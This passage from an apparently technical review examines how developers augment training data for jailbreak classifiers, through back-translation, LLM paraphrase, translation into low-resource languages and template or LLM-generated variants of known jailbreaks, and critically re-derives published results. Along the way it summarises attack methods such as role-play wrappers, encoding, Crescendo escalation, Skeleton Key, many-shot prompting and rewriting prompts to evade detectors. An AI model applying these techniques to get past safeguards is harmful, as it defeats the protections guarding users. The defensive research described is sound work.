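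Back-translation can change a question very little. *LJ-Bench* translated questions into Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish, then back into English. One question, about counterfeiting, came back almost unchanged, with "coins" in place of "currency" and "items" in place of "goods". This adds little variety, yet the change to "coins" slightly narrows the request.

Translation also tends to replace unusual wording with ordinary wording. In the example, "kill a process" became "end a process", which means the same thing, but the classifier can no longer learn from the copy that "kill" can be harmless. Translating a jailbreak may remove slang, odd spelling or strange formatting, which are often features the classifier needs to learn.

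In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tried to make up for this loss of variety by translating prompts into Spanish and back, then replacing some of the words with synonyms. They write that adding the synonym step after back-translation improved accuracy in their initial experiments, but give no figures. They also don't report a control trained without augmentation, so their final results can't show whether the augmentation helped.

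The best model in the study was a fine-tuned version of BERT, an older and fairly small language model. Over 30 random splits, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks on average and had an accuracy of 98.4%. The paper mentions extra benign prompts for testing false positives but gives no false-positive rate. The other two figures are enough to set a limit on it. With $\pi$ again for the share of jailbreaks, here in the test set,

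$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of jailbreaks caught and the share of benign prompts let through. If accuracy is 98.4% and 98.3% of jailbreaks are caught, at least 98.4% of benign prompts are let through, so the false-positive rate was at most about 1.6%. If the test sets had the same mix as the source data, with 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 benign prompts, the rate was almost exactly 1.6%. At that rate, a service would block roughly 16,000 of every million benign prompts.

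Even these figures may be too good. The researchers don't say whether they split the data before or after augmenting it, so there may have been leakage. The task also seems fairly easy, because a model that used only weighted word counts caught 95.7% of the jailbreaks.

### Paraphrase by a language model

A language model can change much more of a prompt than the other methods do. The developer gives it a seed and asks it to reword the text but keep the meaning, then removes duplicates and failed attempts from the output. Raising the sampling temperature makes the model choose less likely words more often, which usually gives more varied copies but increases the risk that the meaning changes. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used a temperature of 0.7 and asked for four styles: reworded vocabulary, terse, polite and wordy, and casual.

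The developer can ask for one paraphrase at a time or several in a single reply. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025), a study of classifiers that recognise emotions, covers both. When the researchers asked for several at once, they either kept as many as possible or added the same number to each class. For a jailbreak classifier, adding the same number to each class stops augmentation from accidentally changing the balance between jailbreaks and benign prompts. Asking for several at once may reduce repetition, since the model writes each version with the earlier ones in its context.

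Requesting more rewrites doesn't produce proportionally more usable prompts. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) started with 1,627 harmful seed prompts. They generated three paraphrases of each and also translated prompts into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and back. They kept a new version only if one model judged it equivalent to the original and another judged it still unsafe. Paraphrasing alone yielded 3,263 prompts and translation alone 2,831, although the paper doesn't specify whether these counts include the originals. The combined pool held 5,056 prompts, about three times the number of seeds. If every seed was translated once through each language, the researchers generated 9,762 candidates and kept about 35% of them.

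Brugere and colleagues used the prompts to protect a language model against tampering with its weights, so we can't tell from their study how the extra examples would affect a jailbreak classifier. Their second filter would also be a questionable choice for training a jailbreak classifier. It keeps a paraphrase only if an existing safety classifier flags it, so it discards the harmful paraphrases that the existing classifier misses, which are the ones a new classifier could learn the most from.

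A language model can also add or drop details. The paraphrase in the table turns "a process" into "one of my programs", which is narrower, since a process may run in the background without any visible program. With a long jailbreak, the model may summarise the role-play, or leave it out and return only the bare request, which is still harmful but no longer a jailbreak. The model may also refuse to write anything, and if it refuses more often on certain topics, those topics will be under-represented among the copies.

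### What paraphrases can teach

Training on paraphrases pushes a classifier to give the same label to prompts that mean the same thing. Suppose many jailbreaks in the seed data contain the word "unrestricted". A classifier can lower its training loss by treating that word as evidence of a jailbreak. If half the copies say "without limits" instead, the classifier has to use something both versions share, such as the instruction to ignore the usual rules. Matching benign paraphrases help for the same reason, because a harmless request for "unrestricted access to my own files" should remain benign however the user phrases it.

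Paraphrasing can't add a technique that is missing from the seeds. If the seeds are all role-plays, their paraphrases will be role-plays too, and none will contain encoded text. The classifier may still recognise a new technique if it resembles one in the training data, but the developer can't count on it.

Hawkins and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by withholding one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data. Their classifier caught between 92% and 100% of the withheld type. The lowest figure was for prompts that make a moral argument for breaking the rules, the type least like the others. In three of the other four types, the prompt claims special powers or status for the model, so withholding one still left similar types in the training data. Some examples of a withheld type may also have remained there, because the researchers labelled many prompts by type using other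 classifiers, whose accuracy they report only as above 80%. The study had no control trained without augmentation, so the results can't show whether rewording contributed to the transfer.

Ordinary paraphrases also differ from text that an attacker has rewritten to avoid detection. According to *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a simple automated rewriter made two prompt-injection detectors miss nearly every attack.

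### How much rewording changes a verdict

If a classifier already gives the same verdict on every paraphrase, training it on more paraphrases will correct little. Two studies give very different impressions of how much classifiers' verdicts vary between paraphrases.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open safety classifiers that judge a language model's replies. They had a small language model paraphrase text from ToxiGen, a dataset for hate speech research. Each classifier gave a safety score from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), with the boundary at 0.5. The researchers counted a text as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases scored on the other side of the boundary from the original.

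Rewording changed the classification from unsafe to safe for between 36% and 75% of texts with original scores of 0.25 or below, depending on the classifier. It changed the classification from safe to unsafe for no more than 0.8% of texts with original scores of at least 0.75.

The high figures depend partly on the definition of a flip. If each paraphrase has an independent chance $q$ of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of $n$ paraphrases does so is

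$$P(\text{flip}) = 1-(1-q)^n$$

If each paraphrase had a 5% chance of changing the verdict, 15 paraphrases would give a flip rate of 54%. The flip rate is a reasonable measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying, but it is much higher than the chance that one ordinary rewording changes the verdict. Some flips may also be correct, because the model that checked whether the paraphrases kept the same meaning was often wrong on a standard test.

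Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 19 guards, models that decide whether an AI agent's next action is safe, on 1,220 actions. They reworded the user's instruction, left the action and everything else unchanged, and measured the effect of each rewording separately. As a control, they changed only the spacing to measure how often a guard changed its verdict when the wording stayed the same.

Under typing errors, the four model-written styles and a human paraphrase, most guards changed at most 1.4 percentage points more verdicts than under the placebo. Two guards built for this task changed more verdicts, ShieldAgent by 3.5 points and AgentDoG by 1.8. Rewording hardly affected recall but did affect false positives. Polite, wordy instructions lowered one small guard's false-positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0. Averaging the two would hide most of this effect, so developers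 have to test styles on their own classifier.

These small changes probably understate the effect of rewording on a jailbreak classifier. An agent guard sees the proposed action and the history as well as the instruction, and in about 60% of the cases the history repeated most of the instruction's content. The strongest guard gave identical verdicts when the researchers removed the instruction. A classifier that reads only the prompt has no other evidence to use when the wording changes.

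### Adding a consistency loss

Ordinary augmentation trains the classifier on an original and its paraphrase as separate examples. A consistency loss also penalises it for giving them different scores. For an original $x$, a paraphrase $x'$ and their shared label $y$, the total loss can be

$$L = \ell\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\ell\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)+\lambda\,\big|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x')\big|$$

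The first two terms reward correct answers, and the third, the consistency term, rewards equal scores. The developer chooses the consistency term's weight, $\lambda$. If a jailbreak scores 0.95 and its paraphrase 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 catches both, but the consistency term still adds $0.40\lambda$ to the loss. This is useful because another small change in wording could push the paraphrase's score below the threshold.

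The third term doesn't use the label, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled prompts. However, a classifier trained on this term alone could satisfy it by giving every prompt the same score, and would then detect nothing. The term also does harm when a paraphrase changes the prompt's meaning, because it pushes the classifier to give similar scores to prompts that should score differently.

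Pinneri and Louizos trained their six classifiers without labels. For each set of $n$ paraphrases with safety scores $p_1,\dots,p_n$, they chose one target score $\hat p$ and minimised the average distance from it:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|p_i-\hat p\right|$$

The choice of target matters a great deal. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful reply get safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.90. Using their mean, 0.37, as the target would push the three correct low scores up, towards "safe". The median, 0.15, is better here. Pinneri and Louizos instead adjusted the target to how the scores were skewed. When a few scores were much higher than the rest, as in this example, they used a lower target such as the 25th percentile, here 0.12. When a few were much lower, they used a higher target.

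In their experiments, the mean and the median both reduced flips but lowered average accuracy on BeaverTails by 0.6% to 1.5% of its level before training. The mean made some classifiers so lenient that they no longer rated any paraphrase confidently unsafe. The adjusted target raised average accuracy by 2.8% of its level before training for the larger classifiers and 2.4% for the smaller ones.

Training with this target cut the average flip rate by 45% to 81%, depending on the classifier. That average gives equal weight to the groups of texts that the classifier first rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe, regardless of their size. Some of the reduction could come from texts moving between these groups. Rescaling ShieldGemma's scores, without this training, cut the flip rate in its ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, although rescaling can't change any verdict at a boundary of 0.5. The gains in accuracy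 are better evidence that training changed decisions, since rescaling alone couldn't have produced them.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on paraphrases in four styles absent from training: Shakespearean, legal, overly dramatic and pirate talk. The table gives the share of texts for which at least one of these paraphrases changed a classifier's verdict.

| Classifier | Unsafe to safe, before training | After | Safe to unsafe, before training | After |
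|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 58% | 37% | 6% | 10% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 85% | 27% | 13% | 17% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 20% | 17% | 19% | 27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 27% | 17% | 49% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 42% | 18% | 10% | 4% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 55% | 25% | 12% | 10% |

Flips from unsafe to safe became less common for all six classifiers, so the training did carry over to new styles. But flips from safe to unsafe became more common for three of them. If the original verdicts were correct, those three would raise more false alarms on harmless text in an unfamiliar style. The study gives no false-positive rate based on human labels, and it covers replies rather than jailbreak prompts, so the size of the effect on a jailbreak classifier is unknown.

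One of the researchers' examples shows how such a false alarm can arise. Before training, the larger Llama Guard gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and its paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. After training, the scores were closer, at 0.12 and 0.44, but the paraphrase, which reads like ordinary security advice, was now classified as unsafe.

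## Translating examples into other languages

A classifier trained on English jailbreaks can miss the same jailbreaks in Bengali or Swahili. To address this, a developer can translate the training data so that the classifier learns to recognise jailbreaks in each language. Alternatively, an operator can translate every incoming prompt into English before passing it to an English classifier.

### Why English training isn't enough

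Before a classifier processes a prompt, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A tokenizer built mainly from English text keeps common English words whole but breaks Bengali or Burmese into many small pieces, which appear rarely in the model's training data. A classifier trained on labelled English prompts learns which English features separate jailbreaks from benign prompts, and a translation may lack those features.

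Models trained on text in many languages partly avoid this problem because they represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, but the similarity is often too weak for jailbreak detection. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on English prompts and plotted each model's representations of test prompts in 11 languages. The prompts formed a separate cluster for each language, so a boundary that separates jailbreaks from benign prompts in English may not separate them in the other ten languages.

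Detection suffers more in some languages than in others. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) gives F1 scores by language on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts. WildGuard, a classifier trained mostly on English, scored 93.9 in English, 80.3 in Spanish, 53.1 in Japanese and 17.3 in Arabic.

### Translating the data or the input

Translating inputs at run time lets an operator keep a single English classifier. It covers every language the translator handles, and any improvement to the English classifier helps with all of them. But it adds delay and cost to each non-English prompt. As in back-translation, it can also remove clues such as odd spelling, and the translator may translate mixed-language prompts poorly. A language model used as the translator may refuse to translate harmful text, which is one reason why *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate to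 produce its multilingual training data.

Translating the training data moves the translation work to before deployment. Jiang and colleagues' method requires 32,400 translations, half of them from their 540 training prompts into other languages and half back into English. A service that translated 100,000 incoming prompts a day would pass that total in about eight hours. However, the classifier learns only the chosen languages and whatever carries over to others, and each retraining requires translating new jailbreaks.

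Joshi and colleagues come close to testing run-time translation. To check their training data, they translate each foreign-language example back into English and run an English classifier on it. However, they use the classifier's output only to discard bad examples and don't measure how many jailbreaks this setup would catch. A proper comparison would run the English classifier on translated prompts and the multilingual classifier on the originals, with both at the same false-positive rate.

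### How MLJailDe makes its translations

To train and test their multilingual detector, MLJailDe, Jiang and colleagues drew 300 jailbreaks and 300 benign prompts at random from JailbreaksOverTime, all in English. They used 270 of each for training and kept 30 of each for testing. They split the data before translating it, which avoids leakage.

The ten target languages were Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. For each training prompt and each language, the procedure was as follows:

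1. A language model writes three translations and translates each one back into English.
2. A model scores how accurately each back-translation matches the original, from 1 to 5. The researchers discard translations that score below 4.
3. The remaining translations go through a check of whether they still do their job. For a benign prompt, a model answers both the original and the back-translation, and the two answers must be similar. For a jailbreak, a model answers the translated prompt, and the answer must be harmful. The threshold is again 4 out of 5.
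4. The researchers keep the translation with the highest score. If none passes, that prompt has no copy in that language.

With 270 prompts and ten languages, each class could have gained 2,700 translations. The finished training set holds 2,232 benign prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks, including the English originals, so the shares that survived are

$$\frac{2232-270}{2700}\approx 73\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1239-270}{2700}\approx 36\%$$

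for benign prompts and jailbreaks respectively. Even these figures flatter the translator, because each prompt had three chances in each language. If the three attempts were independent, a single translation would have passed about 35% of the time for benign prompts and 14% for jailbreaks. Attempts at the same prompt probably succeed or fail together, which would put the true rates somewhat higher.

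Jailbreaks survive the filter less often because they must still work after translation. A jailbreak that the model already resists in English has little chance of passing, however accurate the translation is. If the classifier should flag failed attempts too, this check discards correctly labelled examples. The check on benign prompts may also be biased. Two answers to "write me a story" can differ greatly even when the translation is perfect, so the check may remove creative requests, which are the benign prompts that most resemble role-play jailbreaks.

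### The imbalance after filtering

The filter left 1.8 benign prompts for every jailbreak, and such a shift can change a classifier's behaviour by itself. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a related test on multilingual safety classifiers. Doubling the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set made the classifier pass borderline content that it had previously classified as unsafe.

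The class weights that Jiang and colleagues use to correct for this depend on $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$, the shares of benign prompts and jailbreaks in the training set. The weight of class $k$ is

$$w_k=\frac{1/\pi_k}{1/\pi_0+1/\pi_1}$$

Here $\pi_0 = 0.643$ and $\pi_1 = 0.357$, so each benign prompt gets a weight of 0.357 and each jailbreak a weight of 0.643, which gives the two classes equal total weight. Adding the weights raised precision from 0.984 to 0.997 and recall from 0.961 to 0.973. On the test set, the classifier caught four more jailbreaks and produced four fewer false positives, which is within the variation between training runs.

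The weights balance the classes overall but not within each language. Half of the English training prompts are jailbreaks, compared with a third of the translated ones. After weighting, jailbreaks make up 64% of the total weight in English and 47% in the other languages. A classifier can therefore lower its training loss a little by treating English as a sign of a jailbreak. A separate weight for each combination of class and language would remove this advantage.

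### Detection with and without translated data

MLJailDe also uses a second loss, which rewards it for representing prompts with the same label in similar ways. For prompts $i$ and $j$ in a training batch, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity of their representations, and let $P(i)$ be the other prompts with the same label as $i$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{dist}}=-\sum_i\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{j\neq i}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

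where $\tau$ is a constant, here 0.1, that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The loss falls when prompt $i$ is closer to prompts with its own label than to the rest. Because the batches mix languages, this pulls a Tamil jailbreak towards English and Swahili ones. The total loss gives this term a weight of 0.55 and the ordinary classification loss a weight of 0.45.

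For the test, the researchers translated the 60 held-out prompts into the same ten languages with Google Translate and checked the results by hand. With the English originals, this gave 330 jailbreaks and 330 benign prompts. They report precision and recall, from which the number of false positives follows:

$$\text{false positives}=\text{jailbreaks caught}\times\left(\frac{1}{\text{precision}}-1\right)$$

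The table compares three training sets for the full MLJailDe method. "Plain translation" means translations added without either check.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | Jailbreaks caught, of 330 | False positives, of 330 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 0.972 | 0.106 | 35 | 1 |
| Plain translation | 0.950 | 0.985 | 325 | 17 |
| Filtered translation | 0.997 | 0.973 | 321 | 1 |

The version trained only on English caught 35 jailbreaks. If these included all 30 of the English ones, it caught only five of the other 300. It had only one false positive, but this is unimpressive because it flagged almost nothing.

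The researchers also fine-tuned five models without the second loss, on the English prompts and then on the filtered multilingual set. MLJailDe is based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

| Model | Recall, English only | Recall, with translations | False positives, English only | False positives, with translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 47.3% | 97.0% | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 13.9% | 68.2% | 35 | 21 |
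| Llama 3.1, 8B | 40.0% | 90.0% | 30 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 34.8% | 35.2% | 40 | 65 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 36.1% | 93.6% | 46 | 10 or 11 |

DeBERTa's false positives rose from 5 to 11, but its precision barely changed, from 0.969 to 0.967, because the number of jailbreaks it caught also roughly doubled, from 156 to 320. Its false-positive rate rose from 1.5% to 3.3%, which would mean about 18,000 more blocked prompts in every million benign ones. In a test this small, the increase could still be chance. For Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, translated data improved both measures by a wide margin.

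Qwen2.5 caught one more jailbreak and raised 25 more false alarms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that its original training didn't cover the low-resource languages well enough for it to use the new data. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 2, an older and mainly English model, improved greatly with the same data. A bad training run is also possible, and the paper gives only one result for each model in this comparison.

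### Whether the filter helped

The main F1 score reported for MLJailDe, 0.985, is the best of five runs. The mean was 0.973, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.964 to 0.982. Plain translation scored 0.967 in its only run, which is within that interval, so the F1 scores are not a good reason to prefer filtered data.

Precision makes a better case for the filter. It averaged 0.980 over the five runs, with an interval from 0.966 to 0.994, and plain translation's 0.950 lies below that. The five filtered runs produced about 1, 6, 5, 10 and 10 false positives, against 17 for plain translation. But a confidence interval for an average is narrower than the range in which one further run could fall. For a single new run, the 95% range is

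$$0.980\pm 2.78\times 0.011\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}}$$

where 0.011 is the standard deviation of the five runs and 2.78 is the multiplier for so few runs. The lower end is about 0.946, so one filtered run could plausibly have matched plain translation. The filter probably does reduce false positives, but it would take several runs of plain translation to establish this.

Filtering may also lower recall. Plain translation had a recall of 0.985, while the five filtered runs ranged from 0.948 to 0.979. The filtered classifier may simply flag fewer inputs overall, whether or not they are harmful. Comparing both classifiers at the same false-positive rate would show whether this is the case, but the paper compares them only at their default thresholds.

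Jiang and colleagues also recorded the test scores after each pass through the training data. F1 peaked at 0.985 after the eleventh pass. Two passes later, recall was 0.991 and precision had dropped to 0.843, or about 61 false positives. Stopping training slightly earlier or later can therefore affect the scores more than filtering does. The peak equals the main score they report, and if they used it to choose their final model, they also used the test set as a validation set.

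### Languages absent from the training data

To see whether detection carries over to new languages, the researchers removed one language at a time from training and tested on it. Across the ten tests, MLJailDe caught 285 of 300 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 of 300 benign prompts. Urdu and Javanese had perfect scores. Burmese had the weakest results, with 25 of 30 jailbreaks caught and both false positives. When the researchers withheld six languages at once, recall stayed above 94% and precision above 96%.

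Similarity between related languages may explain part of this. When Gujarati was left out of training, the training data still included its relatives Marathi, Bengali and Urdu. Burmese has no close relative among the ten languages, and its lower score fits that explanation, though with only 30 jailbreaks the evidence is weak.

The test also measures transfer between languages more than recognition of new jailbreaks. JailbreaksOverTime heavily reuses 76 wrappers, so most test jailbreaks probably share a wrapper with the training data and differ only in the request. MLJailDe could therefore do well by recognising translated wrappers. MLJailDe also processes at most 512 tokens, while the prompts in the researchers' speed test averaged 1,526. If both figures use the same tokenizer, it processes only about a third of a prompt of average length and could miss a harmful request near the end.

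Starting from a multilingual model seems to help. When the researchers replaced DeBERTa with mDeBERTa, its multilingual version, the classifier caught all 330 jailbreaks with about 3 false positives. But they ran this only once, and the result isn't much better than the best run with DeBERTa.

Joshi and colleagues varied the number of training languages and tested each classifier on 17 languages, including those used in training. On prompts from their own dataset, the average F1 rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, then only to 85.3 with twelve. The last increase was small even though the number of test languages new to the classifier fell from 13 to five, so a few varied languages provided most of the benefit. Nearly all the languages in this test are widely used online, and languages such as Burmese or Malayalam may need more data of their own.

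### Two larger classifiers

Joshi and colleagues' classifier covers harmful content in general, including jailbreaks. They translated an English safety dataset into eight languages and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. They then added more steps and measured F1 after each one. The first row of the table shows an earlier classifier, based on the same model but trained on English data.

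| Training data | Average F1 on eight test sets | F1 on jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| Translated | 81.7 | 86.8 |
| Adapted to each culture, then translated | 82.8 | 88.5 |
| With translated synthetic jailbreaks | 83.1 | 91.5 |
| With quality filtering | 84.2 | 91.8 |

Translation accounts for 17.5 of the 20 points gained on average. In cultural adaptation, a language model rewrites the English text before translation, replacing names, places, foods or festivals with ones familiar in the target culture. This can change whether the text is harmful, so four models label each adapted example again, and the researchers keep it only if the majority label matches the original. The extra jailbreaks, 10,000 English examples written by a language model and then translated, raised the score on jailbreak prompts by 3 points. The test jailbreaks come from the same generator,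 so the gain on other jailbreaks may be smaller.

The quality filter differs from the one in MLJailDe. An English classifier labels both the original text and its back-translation, and the filter keeps the example only if the two labels agree. A second check discards very poor translations. The English classifier doesn't have to be right. If it wrongly labels a harmful prompt safe both times, the prompt stays in the training set with its correct label, and the new classifier can learn from it.

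Filtering added only 1.1 points on average. The gains came from four test sets made up mostly of harmful prompts, where false positives barely affect F1, while scores on the researchers' own general prompts fell by 0.3. According to the paper, the first translated version also went through some filtering, so the last row doesn't isolate filtering's full effect. The researchers report F1 scores but no false-positive rates.

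Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGuard*, found no consistent benefit from removing bad translations. They trained a model to recognise bad translations, removed the ones it identified from the training data, and retrained two classifiers. The Ministral-based classifier improved on most test sets, while the Qwen2.5-based one got worse. The researchers suggest that training on bad translations may have helped the Qwen2.5 classifier handle the untidy text in some of the tests.

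They checked the translators by asking GPT-4o to grade translations of 1,725 English prompts and the replies to them, and quality varied widely. TowerInstruct, a translation model that doesn't support Hindi, produced bad Hindi translations for 1,691 of the prompts, while another model, NLLB, did so for only 69. For French, GPT-4o judged 87% of TowerInstruct's translated prompts entirely correct but only 28% of the replies. Replies are usually longer and offer more chances for error, and the same is likely true of long jailbreaks.

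PolyGuard also scored lower on prompts that switch between languages. On one collection of harmful prompts, the Qwen2.5 version had an F1 of 94.1 in English and 88.6 when each prompt mixed several languages. Translating whole prompts doesn't produce mixed-language examples, so a developer would have to make them separately.

### Translated and native data

Translated prompts take their topics, phrasing and attack methods from English. Prompts that people write in their own language might contain things that translated ones lack. Kumar and colleagues provide some evidence on this. Their training data combines 1.47 million machine-translated examples with 0.43 million from real multilingual conversations, and they trained three classifiers on each part and on both together.

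| Base model | Training data | F1, translated test | F1, other multilingual tests | Recall, toxic and unsafe text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Translated | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| | Real conversations | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| | Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |
| Ministral, 8B | Translated | 84.3 | 73.9 | 77.1 |
| | Real conversations | 63.1 | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| | Both | 83.4 | 73.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Translated | 82.2 | 70.0 | 74.8 |
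| | Real conversations | 59.4 | 65.1 | 72.2 |
| | Both | 80.1 | 70.4 | 78.8 |

The translated test comes from the same English collection as the translated training data, which helps explain the 20-point advantage in that column. On the other multilingual tests, the two larger models did at least as well when trained on real conversations alone, with less than a third as many examples. This suggests that a real conversation can be more useful for training than a translated example. The last column is harder to interpret because it covers only toxic and unsafe text, so it can't show false positives.

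The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of native writing, because the two datasets also differed in topic and labeling procedure. The unsafe real conversations were mostly about sexual content and sex crimes, while hate and non-violent crime were the largest categories in the translated data. To isolate the effect, a developer could train one classifier on prompts written by native speakers and another on prompts translated from English, with both sets covering the same list of requests. The developer would then test both classifiers on new prompts by native speakers, including harmless ones.

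Changed labels don't seem to be the main weakness of translated data. Three annotators labelled both the English text and its translation for 50 examples in each of 16 languages. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement between the majority labels for the original and the translation averaged 0.94, with a low of 0.76 for Japanese. Agreement among the annotators was only 0.46. They therefore disagreed about what was harmful much more than translation changed the majority label, although they may have repeated their first answer when labelling the second version.

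The bigger problem may be attacks that the English data doesn't contain. The conversations in *Guarding the Guardrails* are mostly native Italian, with an average of three adversarial prompts each. In 198 of the 1,364 conversations, participants tried to corrupt the context, for example by starting with innocent questions and gradually making them more harmful. These techniques succeeded 17.2% of the time, the highest rate among the seven groups of hand-written techniques. A developer who translates single prompts won't produce such conversations. Translated data could still help a classifier detect attacks that first spread in English, such as a well-known role-play template that participants used 22 times, 7 of them successfully.

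GPT-5 detected a much higher share of translated jailbreaks than native ones. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, it caught 329 of the 330 jailbreaks, with 30 false positives. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, it recognised 60 of 91 successful attacks, or 65.9%, from the user's messages. Its detection rate rose to 78.0% when the researchers gave it a description of known jailbreak techniques, but they included no benign conversations, so they could not measure whether the description also increased false positives. The Italian attacks ran over several turns and included attempts to draw out biased or false statements, which are harder to recognise than requests for something dangerous. These differences could account for much of the gap, but a high score on translated jailbreaks does not guarantee a high score on native ones.

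## Templates and generated variants of known jailbreaks

Paraphrasing and translation produce new versions of the same request. To apply a known jailbreak technique to other requests, a developer can keep the jailbreak's wrapper and replace the request inside it. A language model can do this more flexibly by writing a new prompt that uses the same technique but fits the wording to the new request.

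### One wrapper, many requests

A template is a wrapper with a gap for the request. A short program can combine $m$ templates with $n$ requests to produce $m \times n$ prompts, so 20 templates and 500 requests give 10,000 jailbreaks. But these contain only 20 ways of disguising a request, and adding more requests doesn't increase that number.

To see why this matters, suppose that attackers use $K$ equally common kinds of wrapper and that each of the developer's $m$ wrappers is a random draw from them. The expected share of kinds that the training data covers is

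$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{m}$$

With 50 kinds of wrapper and 20 wrappers collected, the training data covers about 33% of the kinds. Collecting 20 more wrappers raises coverage to 55%, but collecting more requests leaves it at 33% because the formula doesn't include the number of requests, $n$.

Extra requests are still useful. If all the role-play prompts in the training data are about weapons, the classifier may learn that combination and miss a role-play prompt about fraud. Pairing every wrapper with every request prevents this. Harmless requests need to go into the wrappers too, or the classifier may learn to flag the wrapper regardless of what it contains.

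Filling a template with more requests doesn't vary the text around the gap, so a classifier can memorise a phrase from that text and may miss an attack that changes the phrase. Some requests also fit a template badly. A template that asks the model to complete a computer program suits a request for malicious code but looks odd around a request for a hateful poem, and few attackers would send that combination.

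### Composing transformations

A developer can get more variety from the same wrappers by applying several transformations in a row. If $T_1$ puts a request in a wrapper, $T_2$ paraphrases the result and $T_3$ adds typing errors, the new example is

$$x' = T_3\big(T_2(T_1(x))\big)$$

The number of possible sequences grows quickly. Four transformations, each used at most once and no more than three at a time, can form $4+12+24=40$ sequences. Many of these are useless because some transformations only work in a certain order. For example, a program can translate a prompt into Spanish and then encode it, but it can't translate a prompt that has already been encoded.

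Label errors build up when transformations are chained. If each transformation keeps the label correct 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a sequence of three keeps it correct only $0.95^3 \approx 86\%$ of the time.

Combining transformations resembles what attackers do when a defence blocks a known jailbreak, since adding a layer of encoding or misspelling is easier than inventing a new technique. But it only recombines transformations the developer already has, so forty sequences built from four transformations still cover only four techniques, just as 10,000 prompts generated from 20 templates still use only 20 wrappers.

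### From one jailbreak to a thousand

In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and focus on blocking similar ones quickly. When someone spots a new jailbreak, a language model writes many variants of it, a step the researchers call jailbreak proliferation, and the developer uses the variants to update the defence.

For each variant, the model receives one observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. It first summarises the technique in the example, then writes a prompt that applies the technique to the new request. The researchers also write the beginning of the model's reply to make it less likely to refuse. Unlike a template, this method can change all the text around the request. For example, a jailbreak written as a film script can become another script with different characters and a plot that suits the new request.

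To test the idea, the researchers altered each of six existing attack strategies to imitate an attacker who adapts to a new defence.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model keeps rewriting a request until the target answers | Also translates words, misspells sensitive ones and inserts random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or program for the model to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
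| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | Puts many examples of harmful answers before the request | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

Several of the altered versions combine techniques, such as Crescendo with encoding on top. The researchers ran every strategy on three non-overlapping sets of 100 AdvBench requests, one to collect jailbreaks for training, one for the main test and one for the altered versions.

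They defended three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each with Llama Guard 2 as its input classifier. In the hardest setting, they had only one successful jailbreak from each strategy. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy, spread evenly over different harmful requests. No many-shot attempt succeeded against GPT-4o, so its defence used five strategies and about 5,000 variants instead of 6,000.

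The researchers tried five ways of using the variants:

| Defence | How it uses the variants |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | Trains Llama Guard 2 on the variants and an equal number of benign prompts |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the variants but not a set of benign prompts |
| Embedding classifier | Trains a simple classifier on numerical representations of the prompts |
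| Examples in the prompt | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to the incoming prompt |
| Defensive suffix | Adds text to the user's prompt that reminds the main model of its principles |

The fine-tuned classifier did best, cutting the attack success rate more than 240-fold (99.6%) on new jailbreaks from the same strategies and more than 15-fold (93.6%) on the altered versions. The text patterns also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the original strategies, but they and the embedding classifier lost much more of their effect on the altered versions. This is to be expected for the text patterns, which fail when an attacker changes the wording they match.

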